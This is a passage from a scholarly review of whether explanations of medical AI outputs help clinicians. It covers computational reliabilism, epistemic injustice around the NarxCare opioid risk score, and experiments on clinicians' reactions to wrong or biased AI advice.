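The history of medicine also gives reasons to distrust convincing explanations. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing the breast and much of the surrounding tissue, on the theory that taking more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that smaller operations worked just as well. Many women had undergone more surgery than they needed because of a theory that made sense to their surgeons.

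Both sides often cite the same pneumonia example. Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how a model trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. These patients did better because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Using the prediction to decide who could go home would have endangered them. People who favour readable models point out that the researchers found the fault because they could see what one of their models had learned. Those who favour testing answer that the prediction was correct for patients receiving the usual care, and that the mistake would be using it for a different decision. They think developers should test a system on the exact decision it will inform, and hospitals should use it for nothing else. The two views are compatible, because someone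 has to notice that the decision is different before anyone can design the right test.

Durán and Jongsma give the testing argument a philosophical basis, which they call computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. She doesn't need to see inside the process, but she does need evidence that it is reliable, and they name four kinds:

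- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of how somebody built it;
- the record of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- the judgement of experts in the field.

*Response to our reviewers* (2021) accepts that estimates of a system's uncertainty could be a further indicator. The original article's position on transparency is less clear. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out that the article presents reliabilism as requiring no transparency, but elsewhere calls transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

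Durán and Jongsma's conclusion concerns only what a doctor may believe. They describe a system that predicts whether a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. Among doctors who accept a high-risk prediction, some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups are trying to keep the baby safe, and a reliable prediction doesn't settle their disagreement. Durán and Jongsma therefore say that doctors shouldn't follow even a reliable system blindly.

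### When deference is the right choice

If a system is more accurate than the doctor, deferring to it can still be her best choice for a patient. For example, in the earlier table of 100 invented patients, clinicians who saw no explanation rejected 32 of the AI's outputs, of which 20 were right and 12 were wrong. They reached 72 correct diagnoses, but would have reached 80 if they had followed every output.

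When there are only two possible diagnoses, overriding the AI improves accuracy only if more than half of the rejected outputs are wrong. The clinicians who saw explanations rejected eight outputs, and four of them were wrong, so they also reached 80 correct diagnoses. Their explanations had brought them up to the accuracy of the AI alone and no further. (The threshold of one half assumes that both mistakes are equally harmful. If missing heart failure is worse than missing pneumonia, a doctor may reasonably override a "pneumonia" output that is more likely right than wrong.)

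Deferring for this reason isn't automation bias if the doctor has checked the output first. She has less reason to defer when she has relevant information that the system lacks.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Amann and colleagues object that a doctor can't tell from an accuracy figure whether her patient is one of the exceptions. The same is true of a drug trial, which can show that a treatment helps most patients without showing that it will help this one. Doctors deal with this by using whatever else they know about the patient, and they can do the same with AI.

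The classifier gives the breathless woman an 80% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 4:1 in favor of pneumonia over heart failure. Suppose the score is well calibrated and, among patients with this score, those with heart failure are eight times as likely as those with pneumonia to report weeks of waking breathless and sleeping propped up. The doctor can then multiply the heart failure side of the odds by eight, which changes them to 4:8 and lowers the chance of pneumonia to 4/12, or about 33%.

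To make this calculation, the doctor needs to know how well calibrated the classifier's score is and that the classifier used only the X-ray, but not how it works. If it had also used the patient's account, she would be counting that account twice. In their reply to critics, Durán and Jongsma say that physicians should at least understand the input data and its quality, and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. This requires disclosing information that a heat map doesn't provide.

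A more serious weakness of the comparison with drugs is that a painkiller acts on the body whether or not the doctor understands it, whereas decision support changes a patient's care only through what the doctor does with it. Véliz and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate the reliability of decision support, and that a system's reliability doesn't show whether its users will trust it to the right degree. The nearest equivalent to a drug trial would compare patients whose doctors use the system with patients whose doctors don't. Ghassemi and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence in the passage Holm quotes. They want validation to show that patients' outcomes improve and that marginalised groups don't suffer disproportionately, so high accuracy on stored X-rays would not be enough.

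### When the hospital or the population changes

An algorithm, unlike aspirin, may not work the same way in every hospital. Véliz and colleagues imagine a system that diagnoses the severity of cancer and has learned that patients from one postcode are at high risk because a toxic factory stands there. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the system may overstate the danger, and some patients may have operations they don't need. Unnecessary operations are hard to detect case by case because nobody sees what would have happened without them. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would expose the problem, and that the four indicators would miss it.

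Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies between institutions. Their example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and whose reliability differed between Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. So a hospital can't rely only on tests done elsewhere, and it has to keep testing after the system is in use.

None of this shows that explanations would do better. A heat map on a scan wouldn't reveal that a factory had closed. A feature attribution might, if it listed the postcode and a local doctor knew the area, and she could report the problem long before a trial had finished. Cinà and colleagues similarly argue for using explanations alongside trials rather than choosing between them. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients doctors treat. If developers can see that a model relies on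 something clinically implausible, they can discard it before anyone pays for a trial.

They also dispute the comparison with drugs, arguing that medicine expects different amounts of understanding for different tools. Only specialists may operate a radiography machine, for example, because its users need to control the ways it can fail. Durán and Jongsma use MRI scanners to argue nearly the opposite, that doctors are responsible for how they use a scanner even though they don't fully understand how it works. Together, the examples suggest that users should learn when a system fails, which they can often do without learning how it computes its outputs.

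### What the doctor can tell the patient

Holm's main objection to the Validation View concerns decisions that doctor and patient make together. He takes a case from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The system lists the expected side effects but doesn't explain why this operation is likely to have better results than the alternatives. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but Holm thinks this isn't enough for her to make an informed choice. He allows that validated accuracy may be enough for decisions that doctor and patient don't make together.

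Durán and Jongsma would answer that the patient needs an account of the treatments, not of the algorithm. A system that offers a single recommendation limits her autonomy by giving her no choice, even if everyone can see how it works. They want systems to rank several suitable treatments, and the doctor or the software to give the risks and side effects of each. Véliz and colleagues point out that an opaque recommendation can contain hidden value judgements, for example about pain and long life. A ranking could hide them too, and Amann and colleagues raised this worry about systems designed to maximise survival.

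Disclosing what developers designed the system to maximise would address part of this worry. The rest of Holm's demand is harder to meet with current methods, because an unfaithful explanation would give the woman a false reason for losing both breasts. Ankolekar adds that a clinician who has already deferred to an algorithm may just pass on its conclusion when explaining the decision, in which case the patient would think she was hearing a second opinion.

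Some critics of explanations take this concern into account. Health Exec reports that Babic and colleagues accept that, where a fair procedure matters, it may be worth giving up some accuracy to use a model designed to be understandable. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025 and found the case against opaque systems that act autonomously compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

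### What would change each side's mind

Experiments could settle much of this dispute, but *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that few prospective studies have tested whether explanations improve diagnosis or treatment. A good test of the persuasion argument would give three groups of doctors the same X-rays and the same AI outputs, with some of the outputs wrong. One group would see no heat maps, the second would see genuine ones, and the third would see heat maps taken from an untrained network.

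Ghassemi and colleagues would have to give up the argument that heat maps persuade more than they inform if doctors shown genuine maps rejected more of the wrong outputs and no more of the right ones, while fake maps had no such effect. Amann and colleagues would have to stop presenting heat maps as a protection against error if both genuine and fake maps made doctors accept more outputs, whether right or wrong.

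The case for relying on testing alone would be weaker if doctors got better results for their patients with a readable model than with a more accurate opaque one, or if explanations repeatedly exposed failures at new hospitals that local testing had missed. It would be stronger if well-tested systems stayed accurate from one hospital to the next, and if doctors who usually deferred to those systems did better than doctors who used explanations to decide when to override them.

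Better average outcomes wouldn't refute Holm's objection, because it concerns what doctors owe their patients. But he would have less reason to ask for explanations of the AI if patients facing decisions like the breast surgery could make informed choices from the medical reasons alone.

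## The case that AI outputs and their explanations crowd out the patient

Holm's objection concerned what a doctor can tell the patient. Other philosophers worry more about the patient's own account. They argue that a doctor with an AI output on the screen may stop treating that account as evidence, and that an explanation of the output could make the doctor feel justified. Suppose the breathless woman describes her nights, but the doctor prescribes antibiotics anyway because an X-ray result seems more objective than a story about pillows. That would be a diagnostic error, and on this third view the doctor may also have done the woman an injustice.

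### Fricker's two kinds of injustice, and their use in medicine

The philosopher Miranda Fricker set out the idea in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. She uses the term for wronging people as knowers, that is, as people who can understand things and tell others about them.

One form of epistemic injustice is testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's social group. Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017), in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, retell Fricker's example of a white police officer who stops a Black driver and, out of racial prejudice, doesn't believe the car is his. *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (2023) gives the clinical example of a doctor who thinks Black people have higher pain thresholds and therefore discounts what a Black patient says about his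 pain.

Prejudice in Fricker's sense resists counterevidence because the person who holds it has some emotional stake in it, so a false belief alone isn't enough. A doctor who disbelieves a patient because the laboratory mixed up two blood samples is mistaken, but she will change her mind once the laboratory corrects its error.

The other form is hermeneutical injustice, in which people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concepts for it. Fricker's clinical example is postpartum depression. Before doctors recognised it as an illness, women who had it often felt ashamed of failing as mothers. The concept was missing partly because women had little say in medical research.

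Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd applied both ideas to illness in 2014. They argued that health workers often stereotype ill people as confused, over-emotional or too dominated by their illness to describe it reliably, and that a health system organised around cost and efficiency can also leave patients unheard. Their article opens with a scene Carel witnessed in a hospital, where a doctor was stitching a woman who had just given birth. She said it really hurt and asked whether he was using anaesthetic. He answered that there was no need because he had nearly finished. Carel and Kidd concluded that nobody had acted on her testimony.

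Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025) suggest another possible reading of the scene in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*. Injecting a local anaesthetic also hurts, and would have taken at least two pinpricks. If the doctor had one stitch left, he may have believed the woman and decided that an injection would only add to her pain. In that case, his fault was failing to explain himself. The published account includes neither his reasons nor her view of what happened. The same difficulty arises with AI, since an observer can see that a doctor didn't act on what a patient said but not see why.

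These philosophers all accept that doctors shouldn't believe everything they hear. Crichton and colleagues grant that there is good reason to doubt a known liar, and Della Croce (2023), in *Epistemic Injustice and Nonmaleficence*, adds that a doctor commits no testimonial injustice by rightly discounting a patient's report, such as one made during a psychotic episode.

### How a score becomes the test of a patient's word

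Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, argues that a risk score can cause testimonial injustice, using the example of software that estimates how likely a patient is to misuse opioids. If an X-ray shows a broken bone, the doctor hardly needs to wonder whether the patient is honest about the pain. With chronic pain there may be nothing to see, so the doctor looks for signs of whether to believe the patient. Fricker calls these signs markers of trustworthiness, and gives the example of being a gentleman in seventeenth-century England.

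Pozzi's argument starts with the authority of the score. The score looks neutral, and doctors may face legal trouble if they ignore it. In a companion article, *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023), she compares this authority with that of a doctor who interprets a CT scan. The doctor has earned her authority through training and experience that others can assess, whereas nobody outside the company can assess the grounds for the score.

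The score is also hard to contest. The company keeps the formula secret, and a doctor who learns something relevant from the patient can't enter it to get a revised result. Pozzi calls this a "contestability vacuum".

If a patient with a high score says she has never misused opioids, Pozzi thinks that doctors tend to treat the score as a reason to doubt her statement, rather than the other way around. The patient can't easily remove that doubt by explaining herself, because someone who did misuse opioids might say the same thing.

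Finally, the problem becomes structural. If one prejudiced doctor dismisses a patient, a colleague may notice and correct it, but every doctor and pharmacist who looks her up sees the same score. Pozzi cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's point that institutions can exclude people's testimony without anyone deciding to.

In the companion article, Pozzi also finds hermeneutical injustice, arguing that the software in effect redefines "high risk of misuse" and that neither doctors nor patients can correct the definition. This argument is less convincing than her one about testimony. Women with postpartum depression had no concept for their illness before doctors recognised it, whereas a patient with a misleading opioid score knows what addiction is and that she doesn't have it. She lacks information about the score and a way to change it.

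### NarxCare

American states record prescriptions for controlled drugs in databases called prescription drug monitoring programmes. NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss), adds scores to these databases. According to Marketplace's *Artificial intelligence may influence whether you can get pain medication* (2023), it gives each patient three Narx Scores, based on prescriptions for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, and an Overdose Risk Score, based on factors including dosage and the number of doctors and pharmacies the patient has used.

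In *Dosing Discrimination*, the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva (2022) gives a more troubling list that includes criminal history, sexual trauma, method of payment and distance travelled for treatment. Bamboo Health did not give Marketplace the formula, so outsiders can't tell which list is more accurate. If Oliva is right, a woman's score may rise because she reported a sexual assault or because she lives far from a pharmacy. Even on the shorter list, someone whose illness requires several specialists may look like a "doctor shopper", a person who goes from doctor to doctor to collect drugs.

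The New York Times' *Say Hello to Your Addiction Risk Score* (2024) describes a Michigan surgeon who looked up his patient's existing prescriptions, as the law required, before prescribing opioids after an operation. A score appeared on his screen, indicating that the patient had an elevated risk of addiction. It came from NarxCare, which most state monitoring databases, major hospitals and pharmacy chains used by then.

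Bamboo Health states that nobody should refuse or provide medication on the basis of NarxCare alone. But doctors have an incentive to refuse opioids to high-scoring patients. Oliva warns that doctors who prescribe them risk being labelled overprescribers and even losing their licences. A doctor who wrongly refuses leaves the patient in pain but faces much less risk herself.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Marketplace mentions a peer-reviewed study that found the Narx Score could be useful as an initial screening tool. In 2021, Cochran and colleagues compared one NarxCare measure with a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use. Patients flagged by the measure but not by the questionnaire were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain, which suggests that the measure partly reflects illness. The comparison can't establish whether the score or the patient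 is more reliable, because the researchers in effect assumed that patients' own answers to the questionnaire were right. Also in 2021, Delcher and colleagues found that 20% of the patients flagged for apparent doctor and pharmacy shopping had cancer.

The rarity of opioid misuse makes it even harder to predict. Northeastern University's notice of the Times article quotes Angela Kilby, an economist who has studied algorithms like NarxCare, comparing the task to finding a needle in a haystack. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients misuse opioids, and that a score flags 80% of those 20 and 10% of everyone else. It would flag 16 patients who misuse opioids and 98 who don't. If all 114 deny misuse, 98 of them (86%) are telling the truth. These figures are invented, and NarxCare may do better or worse, but they show how a score could help clinicians decide whom to ask about opioids and still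 be a poor reason to disbelieve the answer.

Interviews suggest that some doctors don't ask patients for their account. Pozzi cites work by Leichtling and colleagues, in which clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying prescription records unless the patient had an acute condition they could verify. In interviews by Hildebran and colleagues, one clinician kept the record secret from patients as much as possible, and another used it to confront patients who seemed to be lying. Doctors might react to prescription records in the same way without any algorithm, so these interviews don't isolate the effect of a score.

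The best-known case is that of Kathryn, a woman with endometriosis whose story the journalist Maia Szalavitz reported in WIRED in August 2021. The condition caused severe abdominal pain, which she mostly controlled with oral opioids. In July 2020 she went to hospital in pain, and staff gave her opioids. A couple of days later they sent her home, still unwell, after telling her she probably didn't realise how high some of the risk scores in her chart were. Her gynaecologist then stopped treating her.

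Kathryn tried to find out why. According to the copy of Szalavitz's report in the AI Incident Database, the only other physician she saw was her psychiatrist. She took a benzodiazepine, a sedative, for post-traumatic stress disorder, and people who take such sedatives with opioids are more likely to overdose. She then found another possible reason, that medicines for her two sick dogs might have counted towards her score. Pozzi's articles treat the dogs as the cause, but Szalavitz presented them as what "might have gone wrong". According to Pozzi, Kathryn never managed to clear her record.

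Other patients believe that a score has harmed them. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes a 34-year-old with chronic pain who was convinced that her scores had made her care worse and thought that her operations and many doctors had counted against her. Such accounts show how a score could harm a patient, but not how often this happens.

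### Would an explanation have helped Kathryn?

A feature attribution for Kathryn might have listed opioid prescriptions, benzodiazepine prescriptions and several prescribers. Each item would have matched her record and sounded like a good reason for caution. Her doctors would probably have found the refusal easier to defend.

McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, explain why errors of this kind are hard to see. If a heat map for a collapsed lung highlights the patient's shoulder, a doctor can tell at once that something is wrong. But if software gives "history of suicidality" as the reason for a high suicide risk, the reason sounds right whether or not that history matters to the patient's present state. They also cite research in which clinicians tended to see explanations as a way to justify their decisions. Such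 justification is especially useful to a doctor who fears for her licence.

If the explanation had listed every drug with its prescriber's name, someone might have noticed that one prescriber was a vet. Kathryn was the person most likely to notice, so the hospital would have had to show her the list and ask her about it before deciding. Somebody would also have needed the power to correct the record. Kathryn worked out by herself what had probably happened, but she had no way to act on it. Ploug and Holm's proposals on patients' data fit her case better than a ranking of features would.

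Even a corrected record would have left out what Kathryn wanted from treatment. In her 2019 article *Computer knows best?*, Rosalind McDougall argues for "value-flexibility" in medical AI, so that systems can accommodate different patients' values. A score that measures only the risk of dependence treats patients alike even when their values differ. One woman might accept some risk to keep working, while another who has seen addiction in her family might prefer to live with more pain.

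Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, turn this into a test of whether people really control a system. They think the whole arrangement of software, staff and rules has to respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved, including patients, and that a doctor's ability to override the system isn't enough. In Kathryn's case, a human made the decision, but nothing Kathryn knew or wanted could affect it.

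They accept that testimony matters more in some settings than others, and suggest that it may be secondary in radiology. That is plausible for reading an image but less so for diagnosing a patient. A radiologist can describe the whitening in the breathless woman's lung without speaking to her, but it was her account of sleeping propped up that pointed to heart failure.

### Hummel's reply

Hummel (2026) argues in *Privilege Under Review* that people who accuse medical AI of epistemic injustice often assume what they need to show. A doctor may discount a patient's account for many reasons, but on Fricker's definition this is an epistemic injustice only if prejudice is one of them. Researchers have studied automation bias much more thoroughly than prejudice in this setting, but a doctor with automation bias might follow the AI's score whoever the patient was. Her poor judgement might harm the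 patient, but the fault wouldn't be prejudice. It would also need a different remedy, since training doctors to recognise their prejudices wouldn't stop them trusting software too much.

Pozzi could answer, following Anderson, that if an institution can silence patients without anyone intending it, the doctor's motives don't settle whether there is an injustice. Hummel allows for theories that locate the injustice in something other than prejudice, but he wants evidence for whatever they name instead.

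Hummel also argues that the evidence sometimes justifies giving a person's account less weight. Following the philosopher Morten Fibieger Byskov, he holds that people can be wronged as knowers only if they have relevant knowledge. A pilot does passengers no injustice by ignoring their views on how to fly, even though they care about a safe flight. If a well-tested score predicted addiction better than patients or doctors could, a doctor who preferred it on that question might be giving everyone the credibility they deserved. Hummel restricts this to narrow, validated tasks. Kathryn's doctors would still have had to listen to her about her pain and what relieved it, because NarxCare doesn't measure either.

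Even proof that a system treats patients unjustly wouldn't settle whether to use it. Hummel thinks epistemic justice has to be weighed against other goods, including the quality of care, just as doctors already weigh a patient's autonomy against her welfare. An accurate system could also support the accounts of patients whom doctors wrongly disbelieve.

Others also doubt the evidence. In a 2023 article on psychiatry that Hummel quotes, Brent Kious and colleagues argued that most concerns about epistemic injustice in health care are "unfounded", and that dwelling on them could seriously harm patients, clinicians and the relationships between them. Hummel takes no side on this. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab replied to Kious and colleagues that good care includes giving people's beliefs the credence they merit. Nielsen and colleagues found no study that measured how common epistemic injustice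 is in medicine, and no validated way to measure it. They complain that later authors cite the early articles as proof that it is common, although Carel and Kidd had acknowledged the lack of evidence.

Hummel agrees with Pozzi that NarxCare involves an injustice. He relies on signs that the system is inaccurate, including the study by Cochran and colleagues, and on the fact that doctors effectively have to use it. But his argument doesn't meet the standard he sets for others. Inaccuracy suggests that patients knew something the score missed, which satisfies Byskov's condition. The inaccuracy doesn't show that doctors ignored patients out of prejudice, and Hummel doesn't say which other source of injustice he has in mind.

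Hummel concedes more about how people define a medical problem. If a monitoring system reduces prescriptions, clinics may come to treat fewer prescriptions as the goal, and patients in pain have relevant knowledge about whether it should be. He thinks people can notice and reverse such shifts, though he accepts that companies and institutions with more power than patients may drive them.

Hummel's most important concession is that the demand for evidence can itself exclude patients. People with fibromyalgia have persistent pain that established tests don't detect. When they say that doctors dismissed them, researchers who accept only established kinds of evidence may dismiss them again. Hummel still sees no way to do without evidence, and asks for a broader and more provisional idea of what it includes. The burden of proof is also uneven in practice. Kathryn would have needed the formula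 to prove what had gone wrong, and the company had it.

### Telling prejudice from over-reliance

A vignette study could separate automation bias from prejudice. Researchers would give doctors the same written complaint of pain and vary the score and the patient's race or sex. If a high score made doctors doubt all patients equally, automation bias would be the more likely explanation. If it made them doubt Black patients more than white patients with the same score, that would be evidence of prejudice. The researchers could then reveal that the score came from a dog's prescriptions. Some doctors would be slow to revise a first impression of any patient, but doctors who kept doubting only some groups would show the resistance to counterevidence that Fricker describes.

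Pozzi's structural claim needs evidence from real clinics. It would gain support if doctors asked fewer questions after seeing a score, if patients with high scores met the same refusal from one doctor after another, and if those patients rarely managed to correct mistakes. Opinion surveys can't show whether these things happen. *Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge and colleagues, 2025) collected the views of 20 people in the UK and identified epistemic injustice as one of their concerns, but it asked what they expected of medical AI and did not measure how often they went unheard.

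Hummel's defence of deference would be stronger if researchers followed patients over time and found that a score predicted misuse better than the doctor's unaided judgement or the patient's own. A trial would also have to show that clinics using the score had fewer overdoses without leaving more people in untreated pain, including people with cancer or disabilities. Patients would need a say in choosing those outcomes. If researchers measured only opioid prescriptions, they would count sending Kathryn home as a success.

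## Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

Supporters and critics of explanations disagree most directly about what clinicians do when an AI output is wrong. Few experiments include some wrong advice, show explanations to only some clinicians, and report results separately for right and wrong advice. Two fairly large experiments that did all three reached different results.

### Heat maps that coloured the wrong part of the X-ray

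Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the better known of the two in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants why patients were in acute respiratory failure, meaning their lungs couldn't take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. The clinicians judged each cause separately, because a patient can have more than one.

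Each clinician received nine written cases online, each with the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Miliard reports in *JAMA research* that the first two cases came without AI. Six others came with an AI model's ratings, and for three of those the researchers used deliberately biased models. The remaining case came with the opinion of a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the ratings and the other 231 to see the ratings alone.

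A heat map should reveal biases like these. One model rated pneumonia as highly likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. A clinician who understood such a map would have had good reason to ignore the rating.

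Without AI, the clinicians' judgements were correct 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, as reported by The Hospitalist.

| AI model | Ratings alone | Ratings with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps lost 2.2 points less than those who didn't. This difference wasn't statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it, though it was in the direction that supporters of explanations would predict. Even if the effect was real, the heat maps prevented only about a fifth of the loss.

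The biased ratings mainly lowered specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. Clinicians more often diagnosed conditions that their patients didn't have, as the breathless woman's doctor would if she accepted the classifier's "pneumonia".

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had made the faults obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them. To use the map, a clinician had to know that the colour showed what the model had relied on, recognise that bone density is not evidence of pneumonia, and then disregard the rating. The accuracy figures can't show which of these steps went wrong. The setting may also have mattered, since clinicians face no consequences for careless answers to an online survey.

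Software that analyses X-rays can't qualify for the US exemption, but this experiment does test the assumption behind the exemption, in a case where clinicians could look at the basis for the advice and that basis was plainly bad.

### Written reasons for ordinary mistakes

*AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, used text instead of images and did not script the AI's mistakes. The study recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a Chinese teaching hospital and gave each of them 15 cases with five possible diagnoses. For each case, students divided 100 percentage points among the five diagnoses, then did so again after seeing advice from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that had been right about 73.4% of the time in pilot tests. Students earned more money for putting more points on the right diagnosis, and their answers also determined the size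 of a donation to patients.

Half of the advice came with reasons. For example, the AI might recommend a diagnosis because the patient had pain in the lower right abdomen, a raised white cell count and tenderness at a particular spot. The FDA wants exempt software to show the basis for its recommendations, and such reasons resemble part of that basis.

"Accuracy" in this experiment means the probability that students gave to the right diagnosis, not how often they chose it. Adding reasons to the AI's advice raised average accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right, but lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the AI was wrong.

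The overall averages don't show which students this happened to. The next table gives average accuracy after the advice separately for students who had started with the right diagnosis and those who hadn't.

| Student's first choice | AI advice | Without reasons | With reasons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% | −14.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% | +13.8 |
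| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% | −1.3 |

The second row is the most relevant to whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. These students gave the right diagnosis a probability of about 80% before they saw the AI's wrong answer. That probability fell to about 36% when the AI gave only its answer, and to about 21% when it also gave reasons. Reasons helped most when the students had been wrong and the AI was right. In both cases, reasons made students more willing to abandon their own diagnosis, whether or not it was better than the AI's.

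Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate the students believed the AI was. Suppose a student has no idea which of the five diagnoses is right and gives each a 20% probability. If she knows that the AI is right 73% of the time, she should raise the probability of the diagnosis it recommends to 73%. If she raises it to 88%, she is acting as if the AI were right 88% of the time. By this measure, reasons raised the students' implied estimate of the AI's accuracy from 83.9% to 88.2% when it was right, and from 75.8% to 79.2% when it was wrong. The students could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, since they trusted right advice more, but reasons increased their trust in both by similar amounts.

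Half of the students received advice as probabilities instead of a single diagnosis. The average loss from adding reasons to wrong advice was larger with probabilities (6.6 points) than with a single diagnosis (3.1 points), although advice that expresses uncertainty might be expected to do less harm when it is wrong. The draft reports inconsistent significance levels for these losses, so the comparison is only suggestive.

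### How accurate the AI must be for explanations to pay off

If reasons help when the AI is right and do harm when it is wrong, their overall effect depends on how often it is right. Let p be the AI's accuracy. Then

net effect = p × gain − (1 − p) × loss.

Explanations improve the average when the AI's accuracy is above loss / (gain + loss) and worsen it when accuracy is below that. The gain is the number of points explanations add when the AI is right, and the loss is the number they take away when it is wrong.

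Khanna and colleagues' paper is still a draft, with one section heading marked "OLD", and it gives three different pairs of figures for the gain and the loss. The table shows the formula's result for each pair at 73.4% accuracy.

| Where the figures appear | Gain | Loss | Net effect | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 4.3 | 4.6 | +1.9 | 52% |
| Main results table | 6.3 | 4.9 | +3.3 | 44% |
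| Text and appendix | 6.0 | 4.4 | +3.2 | 42% |

The introduction gives a net effect of +3.2 points beside the abstract's gain and loss, although those two figures imply only +1.9. The +3.2 comes from the figures in the text and appendix. (It also happens to match the abstract's gain multiplied by 0.734, with no loss subtracted, but the paper's method does subtract the loss.)

The break-even accuracy is even less certain than the table suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the loss of 4.4 points runs from 0.3 to 8.6. If the gain stays at 6.0, the break-even accuracy could be anywhere from about 5% to 59%. The formula also assumes that a point lost matters as much as a point gained, and that students would react the same way however accurate the AI was.

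The formula is still useful for checking proposals. Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations only when the AI is confident, and calculate that this would do better than always showing them. In their example, the AI is confident in 45% of cases and is right in 91% of those. Its overall accuracy is 73%, so it must be right in about 58% of the other cases. That is above all three break-even figures, so if explanations have the same effect in those cases, withholding them would lower average accuracy. Khanna and colleagues get the opposite result because they credit the policy with nine-tenths of the full gain, even though fewer than half of the cases would have an explanation. The proposal may still be good if explanations do more harm when the AI is unsure, but they would need to measure that.

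The policy would matter more in a hospital where missing some conditions is much worse than missing others. If missing a case of heart failure does three times as much harm as an extra correct diagnosis does good, the loss should count three times. With the text and appendix figures, this raises the break-even accuracy from 42% to 69% (13.2 / (6.0 + 13.2) ≈ 0.69).

### Most of the harm comes from the advice itself

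Physicians often fail to reject wrong advice even without an explanation of how the AI reached it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Participants' accuracy was about 40 points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice. The stated source made no significant difference to accuracy.

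Of the 138 radiologists in that experiment, 28% got both wrong-advice cases wrong, as did 42% of the 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Nearly the same share of radiologists rejected the wrong advice both times, but a smaller share of the other physicians did. Physicians were less confident in their diagnoses when those diagnoses were wrong, so some who followed the wrong advice seem to have had doubts. Gaube and colleagues didn't compare advice with and without explanations, so their experiment can't show whether an explanation would have led those physicians to reject it.

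In the other two experiments, too, wrong advice lowered accuracy by more than explanations raised or lowered it. Among the students who had started with the right diagnosis, wrong advice without reasons lowered accuracy by 44 points, and adding reasons lowered it by another 14. In the Michigan experiment, biased ratings lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heat maps restored at most a few of those points.

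The break-even formula also applies to the Michigan ratings. Without heat maps, sound ratings added 2.9 points and biased ones took away 11.3, so the AI would improve average accuracy only if at least 80% of its ratings came from the sound model. With heat maps, the figure would be 67%. If that difference is real, heat maps would let a hospital tolerate a larger share of biased advice. But a hospital could gain more by finding the biased model before any doctor used it.

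### Bad reasons for unchanged advice

Researchers can also keep the advice the same and make the explanation worse. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) asked eight clinicians to set insulin doses for 40 hospital patients. The clinicians worked first alone, then with the AI's dose, and then with the dose and a list of the factors behind it, with at least a week between stages. The researchers compared the clinicians' doses with those chosen by three specialists.

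The clinicians' average error was 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 with the AI's dose, and 0.89 with the dose and its explanation. The improvement from the first stage to the last was statistically significant, but the further improvement with explanations was not. Because every clinician went through the stages in the same order, some of the improvement could have come from practice.

For ten cases, He and colleagues replaced the explanations with nonsense without telling the clinicians. They shuffled the factors and their effects, and experts removed any combination that might make medical sense. Clinicians then benefited less from the AI and sometimes did worse than without it, especially if they were less experienced.

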